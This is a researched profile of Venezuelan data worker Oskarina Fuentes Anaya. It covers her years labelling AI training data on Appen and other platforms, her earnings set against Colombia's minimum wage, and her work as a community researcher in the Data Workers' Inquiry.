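# Oskarina Fuentes Anaya: from platform data work in Venezuela to research on data workers

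## From engineering student in Venezuela to Appen worker, up to 2019

Oskarina Veronica Fuentes Anaya is a Venezuelan data worker who lives in Colombia. Data workers label, sort, check and moderate the data that companies use to train and test AI systems. Fuentes has done this work for about a decade, mostly through Appen, an Australian data company that pays freelancers by the task.

Few data workers appear in public under their own names, partly because many sign non-disclosure agreements. Despite threats of retaliation from Appen, Fuentes spoke on the record in April 2022 for *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe*, by Karen Hao and Andrea Paola Hernández in MIT Technology Review. Other journalists later covered her story, and in 2024 she published an animated film about her work as part of a research project. Almost everything known about her years in Venezuela therefore comes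 from what she said later, and the accounts disagree in places.

### Labels, platforms and prices

Suppose a carmaker wants software that recognises pedestrians in pictures from a car's camera. Nobody can write down a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so the engineers train a model on examples already marked with the right answer. Marking the examples is called data labelling, or annotation. A worker opens a still from a traffic video, drags a rectangle (a "bounding box") around each person, and picks "pedestrian" from a list. During training, the model predicts where the pedestrians are, and a program compares the prediction with the worker's boxes and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. The program repeats this over millions of images.

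A more laborious version, semantic segmentation, requires labelling every pixel as road, kerb, car, tree and so on. One such image can take a person up to two hours, according to *Crowdsourced Production of AI Training Data* (Schmidt, 2019), a study of the industry by a professor of design and media theory in Dresden. Other data work is quicker and unrelated to cars. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) give flagging inappropriate web content and transcribing or translating short texts as typical examples.

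A crowdwork platform is a website that splits a client's job into small tasks like these and pays registered freelancers for each one. Platforms vary in how much else they do. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, the client writes the task, chooses the workers and judges the results, while Amazon supplies little more than the marketplace. Schmidt describes a newer kind of platform, developed around the car industry, that manages the whole job for the client and guarantees at least 99 per cent accuracy. To achieve this, it trains and ranks its workers, directs particular tasks to particular groups and checks the labels before the client sees them.

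Clients and workers have no contact under this arrangement, and Fuentes sees each client as an anonymous ID number. Clients and workers also often know the company by different names. Mighty AI sold training data to carmakers and recruited workers as Spare5. Scale AI's platform for workers is called Remotasks, and Hive's is called Hive Work or Hive Micro. Appen, which dates from 1998, is older than these companies and claimed a million registered workers in mid-2018. Schmidt counts it among the general-purpose platforms that were then turning towards AI training data.

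The workers are legally independent contractors, so the platform owes them nothing when there is no work. Schmidt thought this classification was questionable for companies that train people and assign them jobs. CrowdFlower, which Appen later bought, had already settled a class action over it in 2015.

Companies looked for cheap labour because labelling prices were low. In mid-2018 Scale AI advertised full segmentation of an image at $6.40. If a worker without software assistance needs two hours for that image, no platform can pay a Western minimum wage and make money. Companies had software do part of the labelling and also found people who would work for less. Schmidt estimated that experienced labellers earned between one and two dollars an hour at the time, and beginners much less.

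### Why Venezuela

Demand for labelled images jumped in 2017. German carmakers feared losing their business to Tesla and Uber and began putting billions into self-driving cars. By 2018, 55 companies held licences to test autonomous vehicles in California, and all of them needed large numbers of labelled images.

Venezuela's economy was collapsing at the same time. The country had lived on oil, and during Hugo Chávez's presidency, from 1999 to 2013, it had used part of the income to widen access to education, as *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts. When the oil economy failed, hyperinflation destroyed the value of local-currency salaries. The platforms paid in dollars. Pay for even the smallest tasks compared well with a local wage, according to *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025), a study of data workers in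 Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela.

Poverty alone would not have been enough, since a labeller needs a computer, a connection and the schooling to follow instructions that are often in English. Venezuelans had these from better years. Some worked on laptops that the government had once handed out to schoolchildren. Schmidt told MIT Technology Review that the timing was "like a freak coincidence", and put the boom down to "a mixture of poverty and good infrastructure". The infrastructure was good only up to a point: workers on Remotasks complained that a power cut in the middle of a task could wipe out their work and the pay for it. (Scale AI replied that the platform saves work automatically.)

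The platforms hardly had to recruit at first. Schmidt interviewed three Venezuelans on Spare5, a prospective dentist and two engineering students, who made between $20 and $50 a week and were fairly well off among their neighbours. All three had trained friends and relatives to do the same work, knowing that more workers would probably push the price down. The price did fall, and one of the two interviewees from outside Venezuela had seen her weekly earnings drop from $100 to $50 since the Venezuelans arrived. Mighty AI had recommended most of the interviewees because they were especially successful, so ordinary earnings were probably lower.

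MIT Technology Review, drawing on Schmidt's research, reported that an estimated 200,000 Venezuelans had registered on Hive Micro and Spare5 by mid-2018, making up 75 per cent of the two workforces. Schmidt's own version is more tentative, and the two figures have different origins.

The percentage comes from Alexa, an Amazon service that estimated where a website's visitors came from. By that measure, Venezuela supplied about 75 per cent of Spare5's workforce throughout 2018, while its share at Hive rose from 55 to 75 per cent over the year. *Wer den Algorithmus füttert* (2019), a summary in Böckler Impuls from the foundation that funded the study, correctly presents the numbers as shares of visitors. For the headcount, Schmidt started from the Hive chief executive's statement that the platform had grown from 100,000 to 300,000 workers in the first half of 2018. Spare5 was also growing quickly,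 and he inferred that "at least 200,000" Venezuelans must have been looking for work on the two platforms.

The figures of 200,000 and 75 per cent do not fit together. Schmidt lists 300,000 workers for Hive and 500,000 for Spare5, and three quarters of that total is 600,000. Dormant accounts might explain some of the gap, as might people who signed up to both platforms, since many workers moved between them. It is safest to read 200,000 as the minimum number of job seekers and 75 per cent as a share of the workers active on the sites.

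Neither number covers Appen, the platform Fuentes used, because its clients and workers visited the same website and traffic data could not separate them. MIT Technology Review does report, also from Schmidt's research, that Appen sign-ups from Venezuela rose dramatically. Schmidt's data for 2018 show Remotasks drawing 31 per cent of its workers from the Philippines and another 31 per cent from India, and Scale AI began its big recruiting push in Venezuela in 2019. Rest of World, a technology news site, therefore overstated the Venezuelan share when it wrote in 2025 that Venezuelans formed up to 75 per cent of Scale AI's workforce in 2018.

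Schmidt's traffic data also led to the longest study of these workers so far. Julián Posada, then a doctoral student in Toronto and now at Yale, heard him present the Venezuelan numbers at a conference and chose his dissertation topic because of them, as he recalled in the interview *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026). The resulting book, *Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026), draws on interviews with 38 data workers and analysis of web traffic and the instructions given to annotators. Posada argues that the platforms capitalised on the country's instability, rather than merely happening upon cheap labour, and drew value from people who had few alternatives. He connects this pattern to the colonial extraction of resources.

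The book opens with a couple, whom Posada calls María and Rogelio, returning to Venezuela from Bogotá after losing their income in the pandemic. These pages also appeared separately as *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*. The couple's 13-year-old son opens an account on Hive, labels cars and road signs on an old school laptop, and eventually earns 18 cents. His father makes just over two dollars on his first day and moves the money to PayPal to check that it is real. Soon all four family members are working, the children on road images and the parents on supermarket and warehouse goods. They earn $20 on their best day, in December 2020. By the summer of 2021 they can no longer earn the $5 a week that Hive requires before it pays out.

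Thirty-eight interviews are too few to show how common that dependence was, but *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* reports a survey of 214 workers in Venezuela from 2021 and 2022. Platform work was the main source of income for three quarters of them, and fewer than a fifth also had a salaried job. Many were university-educated engineers and scientists. The study calls this a "virtual brain drain", in which people stay in the country while their skills go to low-priced tasks for foreign clients. Posada's interviews and the survey both date from after Fuentes had left, when the pandemic had made matters worse, but her own route into the work was similar.

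### An engineer's side job

Fuentes studied oil and gas engineering while Venezuela's state oil company was still bringing in great wealth. She did well and got an internship, which led to an offer of a full-time job after graduation. In the final year of her master's programme, oil prices were falling and the economy was already starting to collapse. She heard about platforms that paid for small online tasks, and friends recommended Appen because "this one actually pays".

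She worked on one of the government's school laptops during breaks from writing her thesis, and saved $10 to $15 a week for the hard times she expected. Schmidt's interviewees earned well over that, but they had come to depend on the work, while she was still a student with a job waiting for her. Spending the money in Venezuela took some effort because most places did not accept payment from electronic wallets, and the black market for exchanging these balances into local currency was full of scams and high commissions.

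By the time she graduated, the salary in her job offer no longer covered basic living costs, and new graduates had nothing better to apply for.

### When she began

The sources give three different starting dates. In *Venezuelan migrants paid incredibly low wages to train generative AI algorithms*, published in El País in June 2023, Medina (2023) wrote that the crisis had pushed Fuentes into the work seven years earlier, in about 2016. WIRED's coverage from the same year also implies 2016. Fuentes Anaya (2024) wrote in *Life of a Latin American Data Worker*, the text that accompanies her film, that she had been doing data work "for over ten years", mainly on Appen, which would put her start in 2014 at the latest. Rest of World's phrase "the past decade", from April 2025, implies about 2015.

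The best check on the date is the order of events in MIT Technology Review, which gives no year for her start but places it in the final year of her master's, when oil prices were already falling. World oil prices stayed above $100 a barrel until the second half of 2014, so an earlier start does not fit. It does not fit the end of her studies either, because she graduated into hyperinflation, which Schmidt dates to around 2017 and 2018, when the specialist platforms were scaling up. Someone writing a thesis in 2016 could easily have graduated then, but someone in her final year in 2013 would have needed several more years to finish.

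She probably rounded up when she said "over ten years". That figure covers several platforms, so she might have worked on another one before Appen, but in the magazine's account she first learned that such platforms existed in that final year. She probably joined Appen in about 2016, though 2015 is possible. All the evidence for the date comes from her own memory, and no sign-up record is public. If she joined in 2016, it was before the carmakers' money arrived and about two years before the rush of Venezuelans onto Spare5 and Hive.

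### The move to Colombia

In early 2019, Fuentes and her husband crossed into Colombia with enough money for a week of groceries. She had come from Cabimas, an oil town in western Venezuela, according to *Venezuelan AI workers* (2025), which reproduces part of the Rest of World article. She feared for her family's safety if they stayed and was not sure they could afford food. She had an advantage over most migrants because she held both Colombian and Venezuelan citizenship. Her family had fled to Venezuela a generation earlier to escape a crisis in Colombia.

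In Colombia, she first worked at a local call centre, which soon announced that it was closing. She found work at a second one but fell ill days after starting. She then took out the old school laptop and went back to labelling for Appen, this time full time, though she had not planned to make her living from it.

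## How the work ran and what it paid in Colombia, 2019 to the present

Appen paid Fuentes about as much as the call centres had, and working at home let her rest while she recovered from her illness. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that she averaged $70 a week in this period. She bought a more powerful laptop, which soon paid for itself by giving her access to better-paid tasks such as labelling lidar data for self-driving cars. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so the worker marks objects in a three-dimensional cloud of points instead of a photograph. Her husband had also found a job, and for a while she could stop worrying about money.

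This did not last long. Uber bought Mighty AI later in 2019 and restricted access to Spare5. The pandemic began a few months later, and more and more people joined Appen. Fuentes was used to finding tasks in her queue at any hour, but now it was often empty, and work arrived at odd times.

### From the queue to a payment

The queue is a list of jobs in Fuentes's browser. Each entry shows a title, the client's ID number, the number of units (a unit might be a single photo) and the price per unit, usually a few cents. She clicks on a job to claim it, reads the client's instructions and works through the units while a counter in the corner of the screen adds up her earnings. She cannot withdraw the money until the balance reaches $10. In Colombia she can at least use PayPal and avoid the black market she had to deal with in Venezuela.

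When a well-paid job appears, she has seconds to claim it. She once missed a $100 task because she was out for a walk. Clients mostly post jobs during their own working hours, so she now walks only at weekends.

Most of the text in the tasks is in English. Fuentes has sorted products into "jewelry", "clothing" and "bags" so often that she no longer needs a translation, but for other tasks she uses Google Translate. Some clients write clear instructions, some write confusing ones and some write none. One job had a satellite image of dense forest with a key that read "tree" and "not trees". Fuentes tried several ways of outlining the trees and got a rejection every time. She decided the client must want each of the trees, probably thousands of them, outlined separately.

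Appen also uses assessments to decide who gets certain kinds of work. Fuentes wanted more content moderation, which usually pays better, and the test for it required her to judge whether a series of social media videos showed crimes or human rights violations. The video players were broken, so she had only the captions, which were vague and full of English slang. After her past dealings with Appen's support staff, she was convinced that reporting the fault would be a waste of time.

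### Who gets which tasks

Two people on Appen may see different tasks, because the company distributes them according to signals such as location, speed and proficiency. Workers do not know the exact formula. For a time, Appen also sorted accounts into four levels, from 0 to 3, and workers had to complete tasks at levels 0 and 1 to a consistent standard before they could get jobs at levels 2 and 3. When the low-level tasks almost disappeared, newcomers had no way to move up. Some bought high-level accounts on an underground market, though Appen could shut these down for breaking its rules. Fuentes had joined early enough to keep earning. Christina Golden, a spokesperson for Appen, said in 2022 that the company had moved away from levels, although its projects still required specific qualifications.

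Appen once suspended Fuentes despite her long service, telling her by email that she had completed a task with "dishonest answers". A suspended worker loses access to new tasks and to any money still in the account, and there is often some because of the $10 minimum. When Fuentes appealed, customer service confirmed that the suspension was an administrative error, but she had to plead for months, in messages she wrote with Google Translate, to get the account back. MIT Technology Review reviewed this correspondence. Golden said that Appen received thousands of requests a day and answered them by priority, and that the company was seeing more fraud, such as workers using VPNs to appear to be in countries with higher wages.

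Fuentes gets more practical help from other workers. In Telegram and Discord groups, Venezuelans on Appen trade advice and keep track of clients who grade so harshly that working for them could lead to a suspension. They also share software. Fuentes uses a browser extension that sounds an alarm when a task appears, and she keeps the volume high at night so it wakes her.

One group found a way around Appen's distribution of tasks. Each task has its own web address, and any member who opens the address can claim the task, even if it never appeared in their queue. Whoever sees a new task therefore sends the link to everyone else. Each job has a fixed number of units, which run out faster when several people work on it at once, so members give up part of the jobs in their own queues in return for part of everyone else's. This makes income steadier, but it cannot increase the total amount of work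 or the price paid for it.

Rest of World reported that by 2025 Fuentes was in a WhatsApp group named "Task Hunters". She and 19 other Venezuelans took turns alerting the rest, and a member with insomnia would offer to watch the queue overnight. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* describes similar groups on other platforms, whose members help each other find suitable tasks and work out what clients want. In a conventional workplace, the employer would do much of this. *Uninvited Protagonists* (Cierpe and Tubaro, 2025) treats Venezuelan data workers' initiative as a form of labour agency, even though the market makes them compete across borders.

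### What she earned

In the spring of 2022, Fuentes earned nothing in some weeks and $6 to $8 in others, too little to withdraw. Occasionally she earned $300 in a few hours from a high-paying task. A month with one such task and three weeks at $7 would have brought her about $320, slightly more than a month at her old rate of $70 a week. A month without one would have brought her roughly $30. How often these tasks came is unknown, though MIT Technology Review reported that they were just frequent enough to make her average income tenable.

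In June 2023 Medina put Fuentes's income at $200 to $300 a month. That October, WIRED reported that she made $280 in a good month, according to Al-Sibai's summary of the article for Futurism, *That AI You're Using Was Trained By Slave Labor, Basically*. These totals are not much lower than the $300 or so a month she earned in her best period, but she was now getting up as early as two in the morning and working 18-hour days. Tasks paid between two and 50 cents. She typically made about a dollar in an hour and a half, and on slow days only a dollar or two in total.

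A dollar for an hour and a half is about $0.67 an hour. At that rate, she would need 420 hours of paid tasks to make $280, or 14 hours a day for 30 days. That is more than three quarters of an 18-hour day, and everything else known about her queue suggests that she did not have paid tasks for that much of the time. The hourly figure probably describes ordinary tasks, while the monthly total includes a few that paid much better. If two $100 tasks made up most of a good month, for example, the remaining $80 would take 120 hours, or four hours a day, and she would spend most of the other 14 hours waiting.

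It makes more sense to divide the month's income by all the hours she was at the computer. If she worked 18 hours every day, $280 comes to about $0.52 an hour, or about $0.71 if she worked those hours only on weekdays. Both estimates depend on her own description of her day and are for a good month.

Fuentes Anaya's waiting time belongs in the calculation because the job requires it. A shop assistant gets paid for the time between customers, but Appen pays only for completed units. She wrote in 2024 that workers have to be available full time to cover their basic needs, even though they sometimes get no tasks for weeks.

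### Against the minimum wage

Medina's article in El País gave Colombia's minimum wage as $209 a month and WIRED gave it as $285, both in 2023. The labour ministry's statement *$ 1.160.000 será el salario mínimo para 2023* (Mintrabajo, 2022) gives the official wage for that year as 1,160,000 pesos. EFE's *Colombia fija una subida de 16 % en salario mínimo* reported that this was worth $242 on the day it was announced in December 2022. The increase was 16 per cent, so the 2022 wage was 1,000,000 pesos, or $209 at the same exchange rate. El País therefore seems to have used the previous year's wage. WIRED's figure matches the 2023 wage at about 4,070 pesos to the dollar, and the peso strengthened that year.

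The difference changes how her income looks. Next to $209, earnings of $200 to $300 are roughly the minimum wage or better. Next to $285, most of that range falls short, and her $280 in a good month does not quite reach it. Employees on the minimum wage also worked far fewer hours. The legal working week in Colombia was 48 hours until July 2023 and 47 after that, which makes the minimum about $1.40 an hour. Fuentes earned half of that or less. (The ministry's statement adds a transport allowance of 140,000 pesos, which would widen the gap.)

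She was even further from earning a living wage. Fairwork (2026), a research project that scores platforms on their working conditions, put Colombia's living wage for 2025 at 17,090 pesos ($4.43) an hour. Its scores take waiting and login time into account. Of the platforms in its Colombian report, only Cabify, a ride-hailing company, could show that its workers earned that much after costs.

Appen's chief technology officer, Wilson Pang, told MIT Technology Review that the company adjusts the pay per task to the minimum wage where each worker lives, and Golden said that Appen prided itself on paying above the minimum. Both statements could be true of the price of a task if Appen estimates how long the task should take and pays for that time at the local rate. That estimate would leave out time spent waiting, and perhaps also time spent translating instructions or on answers that the client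 rejects. But a dollar for an hour and a half of work is below the Colombian minimum even without counting the waiting, so either Appen underestimated how long the tasks would take Fuentes or it did not set the price by that rule.

On the shortage of tasks, Appen told WIRED that it was trying to make work easier to find but had to strike a "careful balance" between clients, who want quick results, and workers, who need consistency. Clients get quick results partly because so many people like Fuentes are already waiting at their computers, unpaid. When El País asked about Venezuelans on the platform, Appen said it deeply valued its workers but did not answer the specific questions.

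### Five platforms and a missing $900

Rojas (2025) wrote in *New Report by AFP* that by October 2025 Fuentes was working for five platforms and earning between five and 25 cents a task. At 15 cents a task, she would have to complete more than 60 tasks every day to make $280 a month. The platforms other than Appen are hard to identify. Medina mentioned Toloka, Hive Micro, Testable Minds and PAIDERA, but that passage probably describes a different worker.

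Fuentes also told Rojas that one company had failed to pay her around $900 for three months' work after an update to its payroll software. That is about $300 a month, as much as she earned in total in a good month two years earlier. "I wasted my time, my energy and my sleep," she said. She cannot name the company because of a non-disclosure agreement.

Appen also had payment problems after moving its workers to a new platform, CrowdGen, in September 2024. In its *Payments update*, Appen blamed the transfer of payment data for delays and for errors in the amounts that workers saw. There is not enough evidence to connect these problems to the money Fuentes is owed. Rojas refers to the company that owes it as a former employer, and Fuentes was still working on Appen in April 2025.

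No monthly figure for her income has appeared since 2023. Colombia's minimum wage has risen 51 per cent since then, to the 1,750,905 pesos that El Cronista's *Incremento verificado del salario mínimo* reports for 2026.

### How her case compares

In her good period, Fuentes earned more than most Venezuelans who had stayed behind. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) reports that platform workers in Venezuela earned $15 to $60 a week, averaging around $20. If Appen does adjust its pay rates to local wages, moving to Colombia would have raised her pay, though it also raised her living costs.

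For *From Double to Triple Burden*, Mushro (2025) surveyed 30 Latin American annotators between May and August 2025. She distributed the questionnaire through Mechanical Turk, the survey service Qualtrics, and WhatsApp and Signal groups in Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela, and asked respondents to pass it on. Half the respondents said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently. The women most often complained of low pay and a lack of benefits, followed by irregular work. Fuentes has described all of these problems, but she lives entirely off platforms, whereas 71.4 per cent of the respondents had two or more jobs.

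The survey is too weak to show how common Fuentes's situation is. Mushro acknowledges that it over-represents people with reliable internet and electricity and people willing to talk about their conditions. She is also affiliated with Sapien AI, an annotation company. Not all the percentages can be shares of 30 people, because women made up 68.8 per cent of respondents, and with 30 people or fewer that can only be 11 out of 16. Apparently many respondents skipped questions, but the paper does not give the number of answers to each one.

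The larger, older survey of Venezuelan workers in *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* is a better guide, and most of its respondents depended on platform work as Fuentes does. It also found that workers with less free time, typically women with care duties, fall behind, which fits a market where good tasks are gone within seconds.

### Generative AI and the shrinking queue

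"Every year, there have been fewer tasks," Fuentes said in 2025, as quoted in *Venezuelan AI workers*. She sometimes waited months for one. Workers and researchers told Rest of World that generative AI had made this kind of work scarce and badly paid.

The likely mechanism is that a large general-purpose model can now do much of the labelling that once required people, such as labelling thousands of photos to teach a small model to tell jewellery from handbags. The client now needs people mainly to check the results. Developers of large models still buy human work, but more of it requires knowledge that the models lack. Rojas found that Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, was offering $30 to $50 an hour to experts in subjects such as biology and to people who could write code in Spanish. Remotasks, from the same company, paid around one cent for tasks that could take hours.

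Fuentes's own tasks have changed too. In 2022 she was tagging images, moderating content and categorising products. In 2025 Rest of World described her choosing the genre of a film, deciding whether an image was AI-generated and solving a maths problem. Some of this work is probably used for generative AI, but she earned five to 25 cents a task, less than the experts' rates.

The influx of workers explains the early part of the decline better than generative AI does. Her queue began to thin around the start of the pandemic, and by April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, she already had weeks when she earned $6. Generative AI then reduced demand in a market that already had too many workers.

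Appen's accounts support this for the later period. Revenue at Appen Global, its business outside China, fell by 21 per cent in 2025, according to Appen's *FY25 results and FY26 outlook* (2026). In the first half of 2026, it was 27 per cent lower than a year earlier. Appen's *H1 FY26 results* (2026) attribute this to lower volumes of "traditional work", which new areas such as coding, science, finance and robotics had not yet fully replaced. The company as a whole still grew by 17 per cent because its Chinese business grew by 80 per cent.

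The decline outside China may be over. Appen Global's revenue rose 20 per cent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and Quartr's *Appen (APX) H1 2024 earnings summary*, a page that also lists later results, reports growth in China and outside it for the third quarter. More revenue need not mean more tasks for Fuentes, though. CrowdGen's *Where expert contributors shape frontier AI* invites professionals to use their expertise and promises to state rates before the work begins. Appen's *Project Coffee*, a labelling job the company advertised in Colombia, required fluent English, an oral test and a commitment of up to 20 hours a week. Fuentes has an engineering education, which suits expert projects, but in 2022 she still relied on Google Translate for most instructions.

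## From named press source to community researcher and DAIR, 2022 to the present

Fuentes put her main source of income at risk when she agreed to speak on the record in 2022. In one of the threats against her, Appen's spokesperson, Golden, said the company could punish her if the story named the social media platform that was the client for the content moderation test with the broken video players, so MIT Technology Review left the name out.

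Fuentes took the risk because she wanted people to know who does this work and, after years as an anonymous worker, to see her face. She had her uncle photograph her with her dog, and a few weeks later she sent the reporters the picture with the message "Don't forget us".

She was still working on Appen three years later, so the company did not shut her out for good. Complaining had cost other workers more. Ricardo Huggines, a former computer engineer in Venezuela, said that Scale AI threw him out of a Remotasks programme for being too vocal about reduced payments. When annotators in North Africa fought pay cuts, the company threatened to ban anyone engaging in "revolutions and protests". (Scale AI said that it investigates all complaints and may revoke access for poor performance, fraud or spam.)

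### What she has asked for

In April 2022 Fuentes was still grateful to Appen. "I've survived because of this platform," she said, adding that it had always been there when others stopped paying, though she feared it might one day abandon her too. She hoped that in four to five years Appen would become "a more traditional employer", because its workers could get sick and needed security and health care. Golden replied that Appen recognised her and empathised with her situation, but said nothing about employing her.

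By 2023 she wanted employee status, a union and pay for waiting time. Pay for waiting would change Appen's business more than a higher price per task would, because the company would then have a reason to sign up fewer people and give each one more work.

The text that accompanies her 2024 film is angrier. Fuentes Anaya wrote that data workers are "cheap, disposable labor" for companies they have served for years, and that she wanted the message to reach Appen and the tech giants. Yet she asked for less than she had the year before. She wanted the companies to acknowledge the workers and reward them better, but did not mention a union or an employment contract. She was writing for other workers as well as herself, which may be why she kept to points they all shared. She also wanted to correct outsiders who think the work is easy because it is done at home, or that it comes with the pay and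 benefits of a big tech company.

"We're like ghosts. No one knows that we exist," she told Rojas in October 2025. She had made the same complaint in the 2024 text, calling data workers "ghosts to society." In 2022 she had expressed gratitude, largely because Appen paid when other platforms did not, but she expressed none in either later account. By 2025 there were far fewer tasks, and another company had failed to pay her.

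### What stands in the way

Her freelance status is the most basic obstacle. Employers owe their employees health care, paid waiting time and notice of dismissal, but no platform accepts that it employs her. In the United States, workers have sued Scale AI, alleging among other things that it treated them as contractors when they were employees, but a win there would not automatically help someone in Colombia.

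People who live in different countries and compete for the same tasks would find it hard to build a union. Platforms can also move their work elsewhere, as Posada pointed out in 2022: "If not the Philippines, then Venezuela. If not Venezuela, then somewhere else." Kenyan data workers have made more progress in organizing, partly because many live in the same city. Their Data Labelers Association, based in Nairobi, had 800 members by October 2025 and was about to publish a code of conduct calling for employment contracts, fair pay, breaks and psychological support.

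Because of her non-disclosure agreement, Fuentes cannot shame the company that owes her money into paying, and other people it has failed to pay cannot easily find her.

European law may matter to a Venezuelan in Colombia because many of the companies that buy labelled data do business in Europe. Leïla Chaibi, a French left-wing member of the European Parliament, told Rojas that the EU's AI regulation does not mention click workers. Neither does the Platform Work Directive, which she helped to push through in October 2024. That directive covers only work done inside the EU, so a mention would not have helped Fuentes. Chaibi saw more promise in a directive that requires companies to monitor respect for human rights throughout their supply chains. It could cover labellers abroad because it puts the duty on the company at the top of the chain, but by late 2025 EU governments were questioning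 it.

### The Data Workers' Inquiry

The 2022 article that made Fuentes known also quoted Milagros Miceli, then a doctoral candidate at the Technical University of Berlin, about data-labelling companies that advertise better conditions. "Maybe it improves the lives of 50 workers," she said, but she did not think it made the industry's model workable in the long run. Two years later, Miceli's project published Fuentes's film. It is unclear whether the article brought them together. Miceli found her first recruits through her earlier research, and word then spread through workers' networks.

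By 2023 Miceli had grown uneasy about that research. She had published papers and won awards for documenting data workers' lives, but their conditions had stayed the same. "I built a career on those data workers' stories," she wrote in *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry* in 2025. "But what did they get in return?" She wanted a project in which the workers did the research themselves.

Miceli's project, the Data Workers' Inquiry, adapts to AI an idea from Karl Marx, who in 1880 published "A Workers' Inquiry", a questionnaire of 100 questions for French workers. Marx argued that only the workers could fully describe their working conditions, and he hoped that answering would make them more politically aware. The project combines his idea with participatory action research, a tradition with a long history in Latin America in which the people under study help to run the research and use it to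 press for change.

She recruited four others to organise it:

- Adio Dinika, a political scientist who studies platform work in sub-Saharan Africa, helped turn the idea into a proposal.
- Camilla Salim Wagner, a master's student in political science, ran the project from day to day with Sachenbacher.
- Laurenz Sachenbacher, a master's student in the philosophy of technology, specialises in Marxist theory and the history of labour struggles.
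- Krystal Kauffman, who began working on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in 2015, had led Turkopticon, an organisation that campaigns for workers on that platform.

Funders were wary of a project that invited workers to name the companies they worked for and organise against them. Timnit Gebru, founder and director of the independent Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), was the first to commit. DAIR runs the Inquiry with Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute and Technical University, and shared the cost with Germany's research ministry. The team announced the project on 1 May 2024.

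*Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, a 2025 paper by Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, describes the organisers' method. They looked for data workers who were already involved in organising, discussed the risks with them and trained them in research methods. Each "community researcher" then chose a question, investigated it through interviews, surveys or discussions with co-workers, and decided how to present the answer. Each worker had help from an adviser on the team and managed the inquiry's budget. Between 2023 and 2025, 25 workers produced 21 pieces, including comics, podcasts, films and written reports.

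Researchers on two of the other inquiries made very different choices. Three content moderators in Germany adapted Marx's questionnaire for their jobs and used it to interview colleagues for a podcast. They named their employer, Telus Digital, and its client, Meta, so the team gave them pseudonyms and distorted their voices. Botlhokwa Ranta, a former moderator in Nairobi, put her own name on a zine about migrant women who had worked with her. During her research, she found a group of dismissed workers stranded in the city, and she and the organisers raised the money to get 11 women home.

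The workers own what they make. Local lawyers check each piece before publication, and an open licence lets journalists and teachers reuse it without interviewing the worker again. This helps workers who find interviews distressing or fear that an employer will identify them.

Community researchers earned €35 an hour, about what an entry-level researcher makes at a German university, for 50 to 70 hours of work over two to three months. Fuentes would have received between €1,750 and €2,450 on those terms. This is more than she made from platforms in six good months of 2023, and the hourly rate is over 50 times what she typically got for ordinary tasks. But the contract was short, and nothing in the method replaces platform income after the contract ends.

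Miceli and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties with the project. They wanted workers to be visible, but a worker whose employer recognises her may lose her income or face legal trouble. Editing made pieces clearer but risked making them less the workers' own. The workers did not all share the project's Marxist politics, and one openly supported neoliberal economic policies. Some labellers on gig platforms also set themselves apart from content moderators, who they thought had better legal protection, which complicates efforts to organise both groups in one movement.

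The paper also raises a question about authorship. The community researchers have sole authorship of their inquiries, and the organisers say academics sometimes asked them what they had contributed. But the paper about the method has seven authors, and neither Fuentes nor any other community researcher is among them, although her inquiry is one of its three examples. Kauffman is the only author it identifies as a data worker. There is a case for this division, since the organisers designed the method, but it means the fullest published account of how Fuentes made her film comes from the people who commissioned it.

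### *Life of a Latin American Data Worker*

Fuentes belonged to a network of Latin American data workers who kept in touch through Facebook and WhatsApp groups. She was the only one to join the Inquiry formally, but she consulted the others throughout. Together they chose three subjects for the film: scarce work, tasks that arrive without warning because there is no schedule, and poor pay. She wrote that these were the main issues, but not the only ones.

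Fuentes Anaya scripted the film with her peers and recorded the narration in Spanish. For the animation she chose an artist she knew and trusted, whom she credits as V. L. Ochoa-Andrade, so she could oversee the images herself. According to Miceli and colleagues, the hardest part was fitting complicated working arrangements into a short story without losing the context. The film shows the platforms' pay alongside the precarious economies in which Latin American workers live, because a price of a few cents is hard to judge unless viewers know what else people could earn.

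The group decided not to name the platforms or the tech companies behind them, but Fuentes used her own name, and her text on the film's web page mentions Appen twice. Perhaps the decision applied only to the film. Appen had known since 2022 that she talked to the press, so naming it exposed her to little new risk, while a platform named in the film might have tried to find her colleagues.

The film is strongest as evidence of what the work is like for Fuentes and the people she knows. "Everyone agrees with me," she wrote of the exhaustion the work causes, but there is no published count of the people she consulted or record of what they said. The Inquiry also selects for workers who already organise, who are likely to be more critical than average.

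Data Workers' Inquiry presents Fuentes's piece with two others under the heading "Latin American Data Workers Say Enough!" Alexis Chávez, a Venezuelan who has done crowdwork for nearly ten years without leaving the country, reported on Amazon paying some Mechanical Turk workers in gift cards instead of money. An animated video by "Ruba", a pseudonymous worker in Brazil, contrasts the platforms' promise of flexibility with their strict control over time and quality.

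### Public appearances

Fuentes and her peers turned the grievances behind the film into a collective statement, which she used as the basis for her later talks. At the end of October 2024, the International Network on Digital Labor, an association of researchers, held its annual conference in Santiago, Chile. The programme (International Network on Digital Labor, *The Data Workers' Inquiry*, 2024) lists her on a keynote panel with Miceli, Salim Wagner, Dinika, Kauffman and Chávez. Two of the panellists were platform workers, and the panel's subject was workers' "epistemic authority", meaning their standing as people who know the industry and whose analysis deserves to be taken seriously.

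She also testified at the European Parliament, where she called for better protections and more visibility for Latin American data workers. She could speak for herself because she had already given up her anonymity. The German moderators had to stay anonymous, so Miceli read their letter aloud at a hearing.

Miceli and colleagues do not date Fuentes's testimony. Another community researcher, Sakine Mohamadi Bozorg, testified in February 2024. Fuentes probably testified later, because she based her testimony on the statement that grew out of her inquiry. A parliamentary event in November 2024 included a worker from Colombia, and the timing would fit, but it is not confirmed that the worker was Fuentes.

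Even less is known about a talk for the Pulitzer Center, the American journalism organisation that helped fund the 2022 article. The center's page, *Oskarina Veronica Fuentes Anaya*, lists her as a guest speaker but gives no subject or date. Its biography closely follows the one on her film's page, so the talk was probably in 2024 or later.

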